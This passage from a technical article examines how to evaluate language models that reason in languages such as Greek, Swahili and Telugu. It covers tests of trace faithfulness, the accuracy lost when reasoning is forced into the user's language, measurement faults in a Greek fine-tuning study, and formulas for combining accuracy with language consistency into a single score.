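| Swahili, translated into English | 35% | 28% | 30% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Telugu, translated into English | 37% | 34% | 34% |

The trace has a large effect on the answer. With an English trace, the model does almost as well on Swahili questions as on English ones, but with a Swahili trace it does much worse on English questions it could otherwise solve. The language of the question has a smaller effect, since the same Swahili traces led to 33% accuracy with English questions and 26% with Swahili ones.

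Zhao and colleagues report that Swahili and Telugu traces usually help more once translated into English, and suggest this is because the model makes better use of English text. Their figures for this model support this only weakly for Swahili and not at all for Telugu. Across the 11 question languages, translation raised accuracy with Swahili traces by zero to three points, but lowered it with Telugu traces in ten of the 11. More importantly, the translated traces remained very poor, so unless the translations lost a great deal, most of the problem must lie in the reasoning the model produced when forced to write Swahili or Telugu.

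Overall accuracy can hide changes in which problems the model solves, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the sets of solved problems. With A for the set solved with the original trace and B for the set solved with the substitute:

substitution consistency = (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Suppose a model solves 80 problems with each of two sets of traces, but only 70 of the problems are the same. Its accuracy is equal with both sets, but its substitution consistency is 70 / 90, or 78%, because it solved 90 different problems in total and 70 of them with both sets. For English questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 74% with German traces and 28% with Telugu ones.

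### Whether a forced trace only accompanies the computation

Starting a trace with a Greek phrase makes a model write in Greek, but the model might still compute its answer as it always did and produce the Greek text alongside. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for signs of this in three distilled Qwen models. They forced traces in each of MGSM's 11 languages and asked for the answer at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of each trace.

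They use the term "latent reasoning" for computation that produces an answer before the trace states it. With r for the share of the trace the model sees, a(r) for accuracy at that point, and g(r) for the share of correct cases where the answer is already in the visible text, their score is:

latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

This is the average accuracy over all the cuts, counting only answers the trace hasn't yet stated. The table gives it for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the score divided by the average accuracy.

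| Language | Average accuracy over all cuts | Latent reasoning score | Score as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is weaker in languages with little training text, and that the model relies more on its written steps in those languages. The last column gives reason to doubt the second claim. The score is low in Swahili mostly because accuracy is low. On problems it gets right, the model reaches the answer before it appears in the trace about as often in Swahili as in English.

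The score also overstates how much the model does without the text. If the visible part of the syrup trace ends at "15 ml a day" and the model answers 10, that counts as latent reasoning, although the trace supplied half the calculation. Asking for an answer with no trace is a purer test, and the 32-billion-parameter model then solved about a fifth of the problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

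Some of the correct answers that the models gave without a trace came from memory. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each of the problems solved this way and tested the models again, still without a trace. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer to 32% of the English versions, 37% of the Swahili ones and 47% of the Japanese ones. These figures are upper limits on memorisation, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems.

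On the much harder translated AIME problems, the same model's latent reasoning score in English fell to 0.06, a third of its average accuracy of 0.18. The worry about decorative traces therefore applies mainly to easy problems. Even on those, a model that has an answer early may still use what it writes afterwards. In Zhao and colleagues' error test, a wrong number in the last sentence changed many of this model's answers to the same MGSM problems.

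Liu and colleagues also estimated how highly each layer of the models ranked the correct answer, and found similar patterns in every language. The models' internal states were closer to those for English when the traces were in German, Chinese or Russian than when they were in Japanese or Telugu. They interpret this as a shared, English-centred way of reaching answers. That fits the worry about forced traces but doesn't confirm it, because a model could use a shared internal process and still need the Greek text to keep track of intermediate results.

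A low latent reasoning score does not guarantee that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, either. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 in English, mainly because it often stated the correct answer in the first fifth of the trace and then kept writing. Cutting the second half of such a trace would rarely change the answer.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal states whether a problem was solvable, and compared its predictions with the conclusions in the written reasoning. The two matched 71.2% of the time in English and 72.3% in Greek for Qwen3-30B, and 54.4% and 49.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

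These differences are much smaller than the effect of the prompt. On unsolvable problems in Greek, telling Qwen3-30B that it could declare a problem unsolvable raised agreement from 50.6% to 82.9%. The probe can also be wrong about what the model has worked out, and agreement doesn't show that the internal verdict caused the written one. The study is a useful check on Greek reasoning, but it can't replace a test that changes the trace.

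### How difficulty can look like unfaithfulness

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model 100 easy and 100 hard problems in English and Greek, and the model writes its traces in the language of the problem. The evaluator then removes the second half of every trace.

| Problems | Correct with full trace | Correct after the cut | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, easy | 100 | 90 | 10% |
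| English, hard | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| English, all | 180 | 110 | 39% |
| Greek, easy | 90 | 81 | 10% |
| Greek, hard | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| Greek, all | 110 | 86 | 22% |

Cutting the second half of the trace makes the model lose the same share of its correct answers in both languages at each level of difficulty. Its overall loss is larger in English (39%) than in Greek (22%) because it solves few hard problems in Greek, so most of its correct Greek answers are to easy problems that it can finish without the second half. The gap is wider in percentage points, with accuracy falling by 35 points in English and 12 in Greek. An evaluator who saw only the overall figures might wrongly conclude that the Greek traces are less faithful.

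As with legibility grades, the evaluator can avoid this by comparing only problems the model solves in both languages with full traces, and by reporting each difficulty level separately. It also helps to drop problems the model solves with the trace switched off, because they can't show whether it uses its traces.

Published results show the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces, the model lost 51% of its English accuracy on MGSM and 76% on AIME, which has harder problems. In Chinese, it lost 36% on MGSM and 80% on AIME.

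Problems that are too hard create the opposite difficulty, because a model with almost no correct answers has almost none to lose. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved only about ten Swahili problems without the planted error, and it lost roughly seven of them with it. Its score fell by only 3 points on Swahili problems, compared with 47 on German ones, so the point drop alone makes the Swahili traces look irrelevant.

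### When a faithfulness result can enter a score

A result is reliable enough to count toward a model's score in a given language if it meets five conditions. The model must fail most of the test problems without a trace, and it must give stable answers when the evaluator reruns it with the trace intact. The text that remains after a cut must not contain the answer. Harmless edits to the trace must have little effect on the answer. Removing text and inserting errors should lead to the same conclusion, because each test has faults that the other lacks.

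Zhao and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese does not meet the last condition. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the error test suggests far more reliance on the trace in Chinese, but removing the last third of the trace suggests more reliance in English. An evaluator who gets such results should report both beside the score. *ICE* (2026), which scores the importance of individual words in an explanation, also found that results varied with the language, the model, the dataset and the way words were removed, and it declined to rank languages.

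The number of problems also affects how precise the results are. If 60% of 100 answers follow a planted error, the margin of error is about ten points either way. With 100 different problems in each of two languages, a gap between the languages of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

Even a firm result describes a model's behaviour across many problems, and a single altered run can't establish that one particular trace is faithful. To score individual answers for faithfulness, the evaluator would have to run each problem many times with the intact trace and many times with the altered one. Resck and colleagues found that the model's confidence offered no shortcut, because within a language its less confident answers depended on the trace no more than its other answers did.

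If a commercial model doesn't accept edited traces but does show its raw trace, the evaluator can still plant hints and measure how often the traces mention them. The evaluator should report this rate as a separate figure beside the score, because it covers only the influences they thought to plant. If the service shows only a summary, the summary may have left out a mention that was in the trace, so the evaluator should record faithfulness as untested.

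## Measuring what on-language reasoning costs in accuracy

Even if the parent can read a Greek trace, and tests show that the model used it, the model may get more answers wrong than it would by reasoning in English. The evaluator therefore has to measure any loss in accuracy. Small flaws in the comparison can produce a large false loss. In a Greek study described below, an apparent loss of 17.5 percentage points disappeared when the researchers changed only the language of the trace.

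### A controlled comparison

The evaluator gives one model the same Greek questions under each condition and changes only the language of the trace. The answer must always be in the same language and format, because a model made to reason in Greek may also stop putting its answer where the checker can extract it. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* handled this by asking for the answer in the question's language, with the final result in a box, whether the trace was in that language or English.

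The accuracy loss is the model's accuracy when it chooses its reasoning language minus its accuracy when an opening phrase forces it to reason in Greek. A third run, in which an equivalent phrase forces it to reason in English, is worth adding. If the model normally reasons in English, that run shows whether inserting a phrase lowers accuracy by itself, because the language stays the same.

The token limit also has to leave enough room for Greek, which took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on all three model families that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested. A tight limit can affect accuracy more than the language does. Their original Qwen model scored 20.8 out of 100 with a limit of 1,536 tokens, because 670 of 1,000 responses never reached an answer, and 77.2 with a limit of 4,096.

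### Pairing items and computing an interval

Since both runs use the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. Here are invented results for 250 questions.

| | Right with a Greek trace | Wrong with a Greek trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the free run | 180 | 30 |
| Wrong in the free run | 12 | 28 |

Accuracy is 210 / 250, or 84%, in the free run and 192 / 250, or 76.8%, with Greek traces. Let b be the number of items the model got right only in the free run, c the number it got right only with a Greek trace, and n the number of items:

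cost = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

On-language reasoning lowers accuracy by 18 / 250, or 7.2 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 2.2 to 12.2 points. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

Running each item several times per condition is better because a model's answers vary from run to run. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the share of correct answers with Greek traces from the share in the free run. The accuracy loss is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of items. When pooling languages, the evaluator should first average the differences for all translations of a problem. The translations are not independent items, because a hard problem tends to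 be hard in every language.

Some forced traces will drift back into English, often on the hard items, so the evaluator should keep every item and report the on-language share for both runs. An estimate for the traces that did change language is:

cost per switched trace = (free accuracy − forced accuracy) / (forced on-language share − free on-language share)

If half the traces were already in Greek when the model chose its own language, and forcing all of them into Greek lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, then accuracy on the other half fell by 10 points. This calculation assumes that forcing doesn't affect the answers where the trace was already in Greek.

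### The cost of forcing a model

Qi and colleagues built XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 questions in each of 11 languages. The questions come from MGSM, two years of AIME, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tested models with an instruction to think in a given language, then with the same instruction plus a forced opening phrase in that language. The table shows results for their two largest models. The last column is not in the paper; it applies the formula above, using the instructed run in place of the free one.

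| Model | Questions | On-language traces, instructed to forced | Accuracy, instructed to forced | Points lost per switched trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME | 46.3% to 97.9% | 25.5% to 17.0% | 16 |
| | GPQA | 42.3% to 96.6% | 40.3% to 33.4% | 13 |
| | MGSM | 94.0% to 98.8% | 70.2% to 71.7% | Too few switched |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9% to 95.8% | 44.8% to 29.6% | 24 |
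| | GPQA | 32.8% to 94.7% | 53.6% to 39.8% | 22 |
| | MGSM | 83.1% to 98.6% | 75.4% to 71.9% | 23 |

The Skywork model lost 15.2 points on AIME and only 3.5 on the easier MGSM, partly because most of its MGSM traces were already in the requested language. The loss per switched trace is about the same on all three sets. Difficulty may still matter, because the MGSM traces that switched probably came from the languages the model handles worst.

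The averages also appear to cover every pairing of question language and requested trace language, such as a German question with a French trace. They measure the accuracy lost by controlling the trace language in general, and the loss for users who want traces in their own language could be larger or smaller.

Qi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, the distilled models lost 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 12.8 at 14 billion and 8.5 at 32 billion. The loss did fall as a share of starting accuracy, from 52% to 47% to 33%. On GPQA, the Skywork model lost 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 13.8 at 32 billion. The smaller model started at only 26.6%, about what guessing among four options would give, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

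*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* makes a cleaner comparison by forcing models to reason in English and, separately, in the language of the question. It tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, running each four times. On MGSM, reasoning in English had a larger advantage for languages with less training text. The advantage was much larger on GPQA Diamond, translated into Danish and five Indian languages, though it was smaller for Danish than for the others. Accuracy varied less across languages when the models always reasoned in English, which suggests that they understood most of the questions and lost accuracy when reasoning in the question's language.

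### The cost of a language reward

Training can make a model reason in the user's language by default, without being forced. DeepSeek-R1 is an early example. Its developers added a reward for reasoning traces in the language of the prompt after accuracy rewards alone had led to language mixing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the measured loss of reasoning performance as small.

The loss was larger in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, which tried three ways of keeping the small Llama model's traces in Ukrainian. The first added 0.5 times the fraction of words in Ukrainian to the reward for a correct answer. The second added a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the response wasn't very short. The third left the reward unchanged but replaced responses that were at least half English with new samples. The table shows results on grade-school arithmetic.

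| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for a mostly Ukrainian response | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Mostly English responses discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |

Keeping the traces in Ukrainian lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points compared with training for correct answers alone. But all three versions were 8 to 10 points more accurate than the model before training, so a user who had been reading Ukrainian traces gained accuracy without losing anything. An evaluator who reports a loss of accuracy after training should name the model used for comparison.

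Differences of this size between single training runs could be chance, but other runs in the same paper show the same pattern. Four more versions kept about 80% of their words in Ukrainian, three because the team made sampling less random and one because the team trained it on four languages. They scored between 63.5% and 65.6%. The only other version that reasoned in English, trained on Ukrainian and Korean, scored 72.1%. All seven Ukrainian-reasoning versions scored below both English-reasoning ones.

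The team also tested a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model before and after training it to reason in English about Chinese problems. Before training, the model solved 35.8% of the problems when they were posed in English but not when they were posed in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 9.9%. The training seems to have taught the model to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions, rather than to reason better in Chinese.

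Reasoning in the user's language seems to reduce accuracy more on harder problems. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy and hard Korean problems in two ways. Rewarding correct answers moved its reasoning traces into English, while training it to imitate Korean worked examples kept them in Korean. The English-reasoning version scored 47.5% on grade-school problems and the Korean-reasoning version scored 42.5%. On the harder MATH500 set, they scored 46.7% and 30.9%. The training methods also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap.

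A model can sometimes become more accurate while still reasoning mostly in the user's language. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained only for correct answers gained about eight points in both Korean and Chinese, while more than 90% of its words stayed in the target language.

### When another language gives better answers

A model's usual reasoning language is not the best one for every question. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, compared English and non-English traces from Qwen3-4B on MGSM. Depending on the language, the model solved between about 3% and 9% of problems only with the non-English trace. It would also have solved some of these on a second attempt in English, so the fair baseline is to run the model twice in English and count the problems that only the second run solves.

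Ye and colleagues then trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question. They first taught each model to reason in a requested language, using its own traces, which it had translated. Next, they generated an English and a non-English trace for each question and kept the one with the better answer, discarding ties. Finally, they trained the original model on the traces they kept. The table shows the gains over the original models, in points. FORK covers food customs, and CulturalBench covers cultural knowledge from 45 countries and regions.

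| Model | MGSM | AIME, translated | FORK | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

They argue that reasoning in the language of the culture concerned keeps its advantage as models get larger. As evidence, they count the questions that switching language turned from wrong to right and subtract those it turned from right to wrong. On cultural questions, this net benefit stayed stable as model size increased. But the overall gains on both cultural sets were smallest for the largest model, so the evidence for a lasting advantage is weak. Some of the gains may also come from the extra training rather than the choice of language.

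The questions in both cultural sets are in English. If a model answers an English question about Japanese food more accurately by reasoning in Japanese, the user can't read that reasoning. If a user asks about Greek holidays in Greek, reasoning in Greek might be both readable and more accurate, but these benchmarks don't test that.

Mixing languages within a trace may also help, since accuracy fell when Li and colleagues blocked English tokens. Ye and colleagues looked at responses where their trained model hadn't changed its main reasoning language. Responses that mixed languages more than the original model's accounted for a net gain of 0.85% of all translated AIME items, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less. On MGSM the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. The differences are small, and a correlation can't show that mixing caused them.

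Training on several languages doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The Llama model trained on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems went back to reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, but it scored 33.2% on Ukrainian MATH500. The version trained on Ukrainian alone scored 47.6% while reasoning in English. Unlike the models Ye and colleagues trained, the multilingual version had no examples showing which reasoning language worked best for a given question.

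### Errors from translating the question

A model that reasons in English may mistranslate the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether QwQ-32B's wrong answers came from mistranslated or omitted information. On MGSM, GPT-4o-mini attributed 30% of errors to translation in languages with plenty of training text and 77% in languages with little. On GPQA, the share ranged from 33% to 44%.

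These are shares of the wrong answers. If a model gets 10% of its French problems wrong and translation explains 30% of those, the loss is 3 percentage points of accuracy. The judge saw only wrong answers, so we don't know how often it would have found a similar slip in a trace that ended correctly. It agreed with native speakers on 77% of 150 cases in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam.

The paper's example shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a wrong answer. Mike has three remaining pen pals, and the Hindi question says «वे प्रत्येक सप्ताह में 2 पत्र भेजते हैं», literally "they send 2 letters in each week". The English trace treats this as two letters a week in total and gets the answer wrong, while the Hindi trace treats it as two letters per person and gets it right. The Hindi sentence allows either reading. The English original, "They each send 2 letters a week", is clearer, so the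 benchmark's translation may be partly responsible for the error.

### The Greek fine-tuning study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (August 2026) give the most detailed account of how a measured accuracy loss from reasoning in the user's language can mislead. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, using 118,092 training examples, about half of which included reasoning traces. Their main benchmark has 5,156 Greek questions on mathematics, commonsense and logic. Both researchers work for the company that releases the fine-tuned models, so they have an interest in showing that reasoning in Greek loses little accuracy, but they report that none of their models outscored the original it was fine-tuned from on this benchmark.

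In an early run, a fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English. When the researchers kept the questions and answer language the same and changed only the trace language, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, apparently in favour of Greek. They attribute the earlier gap to an easier mix of questions in the English run, but they also describe that run as using the same items, which contradicts this explanation.

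The reported 1.4-point difference is 0.65 standard errors, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 points in favour of English to 6 in favour of Greek. Reasoning in Greek could therefore still reduce accuracy slightly, but not by anywhere near 17.5 points.

#### Random seeds

The team also trained one version of the Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the examples. They scored each run on a 1,000-question test.

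| Seed | Average score | Responses without the requested answer line | Median Greek share of letters in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 1.00 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 1.00 |

The scores span 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training method that the team had seen between single runs. All three models reasoned in Greek. The researchers estimate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per version, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Three runs of a single configuration give only a rough estimate of the spread, which could be quite different for other models.

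The interval from paired items describes the difference between two particular trained models. It does not include variation between training runs, so retraining either model could move the result outside the interval. To claim that a training method lowers accuracy by a certain amount, an evaluator needs several training runs of each version.

#### Missing answer lines

The released Qwen model scored 73.7 on the main benchmark, compared with 80.6 for the original. But it left out the requested answer line on 24% of the questions, and its score recovers when those responses are excluded.

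| Subject | Original, all responses | Fine-tuned, all responses | Original, with answer line | Fine-tuned, with answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

The last two columns may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, because it may have left out the line mainly on questions that were hard for it. Further training cut the missing lines to 2.5% and raised the overall score to 77.2, closing about half the gap. However, that gain is within the range of variation across the three seeds.

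The 6.9-point gap is between the original and fine-tuned models, while the 1.4-point gap is between Greek and English traces from a fine-tuned model, so the two results are compatible. If fine-tuning had damaged the model's reasoning equally in both languages, the second comparison would show no loss of accuracy, even though users got worse answers than before. Someone deciding whether to replace the original model needs the 6.9-point figure, although it comes from a single training run.

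#### Six instrument failures

Kirouane and Petrocheilos list six faults in their own measurements. Four had led them to conclusions they later withdrew.

| Fault | Effect on the results | What exposed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response | A false advantage of 29.8 points for a fine-tuned model on one test, because longer responses lost marks | Reading the requested answer line first |
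| Commonsense questions called for long responses | All 12 fine-tuned versions seemed to have lost ability, by 3.0 points | Asking for only a letter on the same 300 questions, which gave a 1.7-point gain |
| Logic questions overlapped with the training data | 175 of 450 shared a 13-word sequence with it, and removing them moved scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points | Searching for shared sequences |
| One family of commercial models translated test questions and wrote training traces | The original model did 4.9 points worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, while the fine-tuned versions did slightly better | Keeping 250 human-translated questions |
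| The checker read the Greek number 114.200 as 114.2 | Five correct answers counted as wrong, or 0.45 points in mathematics | Rereading the checker's code |
| A default setting switched reasoning off | Missing answer lines seemed to fall from 24% to 1.1% | Rerunning a model with a known result |

The faults helped the fine-tuned models in some cases and hurt them in others, so an evaluator can't assume that such errors cancel out. The number format problem is easy to miss because it would never show up in an English test set. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma to mark decimals, so a checker has to accept «3,5» as three and a half. The letter-only format lowered the original model's accuracy on logic questions to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

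#### The price in tokens

Greek traces can also use more tokens, even when the answers are as good. The median trace of the fine-tuned Gpt-OSS model had 640 tokens, against 396 for the original. For one NVIDIA model the two medians were close, at 638 and 681. The fine-tuned Qwen model used 586 tokens, against 1,788 for the original, because its traces had so many fewer words that they were shorter overall despite using more tokens per word. Evaluators should therefore report tokens per response alongside any loss of accuracy.

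### Beyond small open models

These comparisons of trace languages cover only open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues found that the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also reasoned in English when told to think in French, but they don't report how reasoning in the user's language affects its accuracy. The tasks are mostly mathematics and science, so the results are weak evidence about legal advice or writing.

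Ye and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Qwen3's accuracy across languages on MGSM fell from 17 points in the 4-billion-parameter model to 5 in the 32-billion-parameter one. On translated AIME problems, it stayed between about 7 and 8 points. If the same pattern holds for much larger models, on-language reasoning may barely reduce accuracy on easy questions but still reduce it on hard ones. However, the models were reasoning in their usual language, so these figures only indirectly measure the accuracy lost by changing it.

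If the evaluator can't write the start of a commercial model's trace, the closest substitute is to instruct the model to reason in Greek in one run and English in the other. Without the raw traces, though, the score may be unchanged only because the model reasoned in English both times.

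## Combining the measurements into a score

The evaluator now knows whether each answer is correct and whether each response is in the user's language, and has grades for legibility and coverage. Someone choosing between two models usually wants a single number, but different formulas for combining these measurements can rank the two models in opposite orders.

### Four possible outcomes

Leaving the grades aside for now, a response to the syrup question has four possible outcomes, since the answer is right or wrong and the response is in Greek or it isn't. Let A be accuracy, L the share of responses that pass the language test, and J the joint score, the share that are correct and also pass the language test. A, L and J determine the share of each outcome.

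Zhang and colleagues published all three for several models on MMATH, averaged over its ten languages. In the table, DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a 2025 release of the large DeepSeek model. M-Thinker-7B is a seven-billion-parameter model that Zhang's team trained in two rounds to reason in the user's language. SLC-RL is a model of the same size that they trained with a weaker language reward. The last three rows are not in the paper but are calculated from the others. The models are no longer current, and the figures only illustrate scoring.

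| | Formula | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | M-Thinker-7B | SLC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | 72.01% | 63.67% | 58.59% |
| Language consistency | L | 50.42% | 96.85% | 75.12% |
| Correct and on-language (joint score) | J | 46.93% | 62.24% | 45.01% |
| Correct but off-language | A − J | 25.08% | 1.43% | 13.58% |
| Wrong but on-language | L − J | 3.49% | 34.61% | 30.11% |
| Wrong and off-language | 1 − A − L + J | 24.50% | 1.72% | 11.30% |

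DeepSeek scores 8.3 points higher than M-Thinker on accuracy but 15.3 points lower on the joint score. A quarter of DeepSeek's responses are correct but fail the language test, and over a third of M-Thinker's are in the user's language but wrong.

In the version published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues revised M-Thinker's figures to 65.04% for accuracy, 95.50% for consistency and 63.25% for the joint score. They left DeepSeek out of the main results, so the calculations here use the earlier figures.

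### What each formula rewards

The table shows how the formulas discussed below score the three models.

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | M-Thinker-7B | SLC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 46.9 | 62.2 | 45.0 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.5 on accuracy | 61.2 | 80.3 | 66.9 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.9 on accuracy | 69.9 | 67.0 | 60.2 |
| Product | 36.3 | 61.7 | 44.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 59.3 | 76.8 | 65.8 |
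| Accuracy, if consistency is at least 50% | 72.0 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Accuracy, if consistency is at least 90% | Excluded | 63.7 | Excluded |

#### Joint score

With aᵢ equal to 1 if answer i is correct and vᵢ equal to 1 if response i is on-language (and 0 otherwise), the joint score over N responses is:

J = (1 / N) × Σ aᵢvᵢ

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* defines the score this way, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their main measure. For the parent, it measures how often she gets a right answer with reasoning in Greek.

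The joint score is misleading because it gives the other three outcomes the same zero, although they aren't equally bad. With an English trace, a correct answer scores no higher than a wrong one, even though the parent could still use it. A wrong answer with a Greek trace also scores zero, but she might spot the mistake by reading the trace.

#### Weighted sum

With w for the weight on accuracy, the weighted sum is wA + (1 − w)L. Rewriting it in terms of the four outcomes shows what it rewards:

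wA + (1 − w)L = J + w(A − J) + (1 − w)(L − J)

A correct response in the user's language scores 1, a correct response in another language scores w, and a wrong response in the user's language scores 1 − w. With equal weights (w = 0.5), a Greek trace that ends in the wrong answer, "12 days", scores the same as an English trace that ends in the correct answer, "10 days". A model that wrote fluent Greek but never answered correctly would score 50. M-Thinker gets 17.3 of its 80.3 points from wrong answers.

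The choice of weight can also decide the ranking. M-Thinker leads DeepSeek by 46.43 points on consistency and trails by 8.34 on accuracy, so they tie at:

w = 46.43 / (46.43 + 8.34) ≈ 0.85

M-Thinker outranks DeepSeek below that weight, and the order reverses above it. When the two tie, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 5.6 points of consistency. An evaluator who uses a weighted sum should choose the weight before seeing the results, based on the consequences of each kind of failure, and publish the weight at which the ranking changes.

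#### Product and harmonic mean

The product A × L and the harmonic mean 2AL / (A + L) both favour balanced models. Both are zero if either measure is zero, so a model that never reasons in Greek scores zero however accurate it is. But they use only the two averages, so they don't show whether the correct answers are the ones with on-language traces. Both formulas rank SLC-RL above DeepSeek, although DeepSeek gives slightly more responses that are both correct and on-language.

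When the second rate covers only the responses that passed the first test, the product of the two rates is the share of all responses that pass both tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calculates the share of responses with no line in the wrong language and then, among those responses, the share with no stray foreign word. It combines the two rates with a harmonic mean. If the rates are 60% and 80%, the harmonic mean is 68.6%, while the product, 48%, is the share of all responses free of both faults.

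#### Minimum standard, then accuracy

The evaluator can instead exclude any model below a minimum consistency and rank the rest by accuracy alone. This suits a buyer with a fixed requirement, such as an agency that must be able to show its reasoning to citizens.

However, a small difference in consistency near the minimum can change which model ranks first. DeepSeek's consistency is 50.42%, so it comes first if the minimum is 50% and is excluded if the minimum is 51%. Above the minimum, the ranking counts correct answers whether or not they are on-language, so a model gains nothing by raising its consistency from 91% to 99%. The minimum should apply to each language separately, because an average can hide low consistency in some languages. M-Thinker's average of 96.85% would pass a minimum of 95%, but its consistency is only 82.06% in Arabic and 90.15% in Chinese.

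#### A plot without a single number

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* plots each model's accuracy (A) on the horizontal axis and its joint score (J) on the vertical axis. A model lies on the diagonal if all its correct responses are on-language. Otherwise, it falls below the diagonal by A − J, the share of responses that are correct but off-language. On MGSM, models such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell well below the diagonal.

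The plot also shows when one model is at least as good as another on both measures and better on one, so no weighting is needed. M-Thinker beats SLC-RL in this way. DeepSeek and M-Thinker each do better on one measure, so readers must decide which measure matters more to them. The plot can mislead readers if they treat distances on the two axes as equally important, or if each point is an average that hides very poor results in one language.

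### Why two averages can't give the joint score

Many papers report accuracy and consistency but no joint score, and readers may be tempted to work it out from those two. They can only find a range. Adding A and L counts the responses that are both correct and on-language twice, so the share that are correct, on-language or both is A + L − J. That share can't exceed 1, which means J is at least A + L − 1. J also can't exceed either A or L. With all three as fractions:

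max(0, A + L − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, L)

For M-Thinker, this gives a narrow range of 60.5% to 63.7%, because nearly all its responses are on-language. DeepSeek's range is 22.4% to 50.4%, so with the same two averages it could have given the parent both a correct answer and a readable trace on fewer than a quarter of questions or on about half. The actual figure, 46.9%, is near the top of the range because DeepSeek's on-language responses were mostly correct.

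The range applies only if L is the share of responses that pass the same language test used in J. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead report consistency as the average share of steps in the target language. In the French test described earlier, a model had an accuracy of 36.5% and an average step share of 80.4%. The formula then gives a minimum joint score of 16.9%, but the actual score was 10.1%. A published joint score outside the range therefore suggests that the paper used two different measures of consistency.

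### Accuracy among on-language responses

Another possible score is J / L, the accuracy of on-language responses alone. It seems to measure how well the model performs when it reasons in the user's language. It is 93.1% for DeepSeek and 64.3% for M-Thinker.

The comparison is distorted because it counts only on-language responses, which cover different questions for each model. Only forced traces avoid this problem. In Vietnamese, only 13.60% of DeepSeek's responses were on-language, and nearly all of them were correct (13.56% of the total), while its accuracy on all the Vietnamese questions was 73.31%. DeepSeek probably stayed in Vietnamese mostly on easy problems, as other models have done. All of M-Thinker's Vietnamese responses were on-language, so its 60.53% includes the hard problems too. A model could score 100% on this measure by correctly answering one easy question with Vietnamese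 reasoning and reasoning in English on all the others.

Unfinished responses may also distort DeepSeek's scores. More than a quarter of its responses to English questions failed the language test, and only about 4% of those were correct. It seems unlikely that the model often reasoned in another language on English questions. Some of the responses may instead have been unfinished, leaving no answer for the language identifier to label. If so, DeepSeek's true consistency is higher than 50.42%, and its weighted sum, product and harmonic mean should be higher too. Its joint score would stay the same, because an unfinished response gets zero whether or not it passes the language test.

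### Adding legibility, coverage and faithfulness

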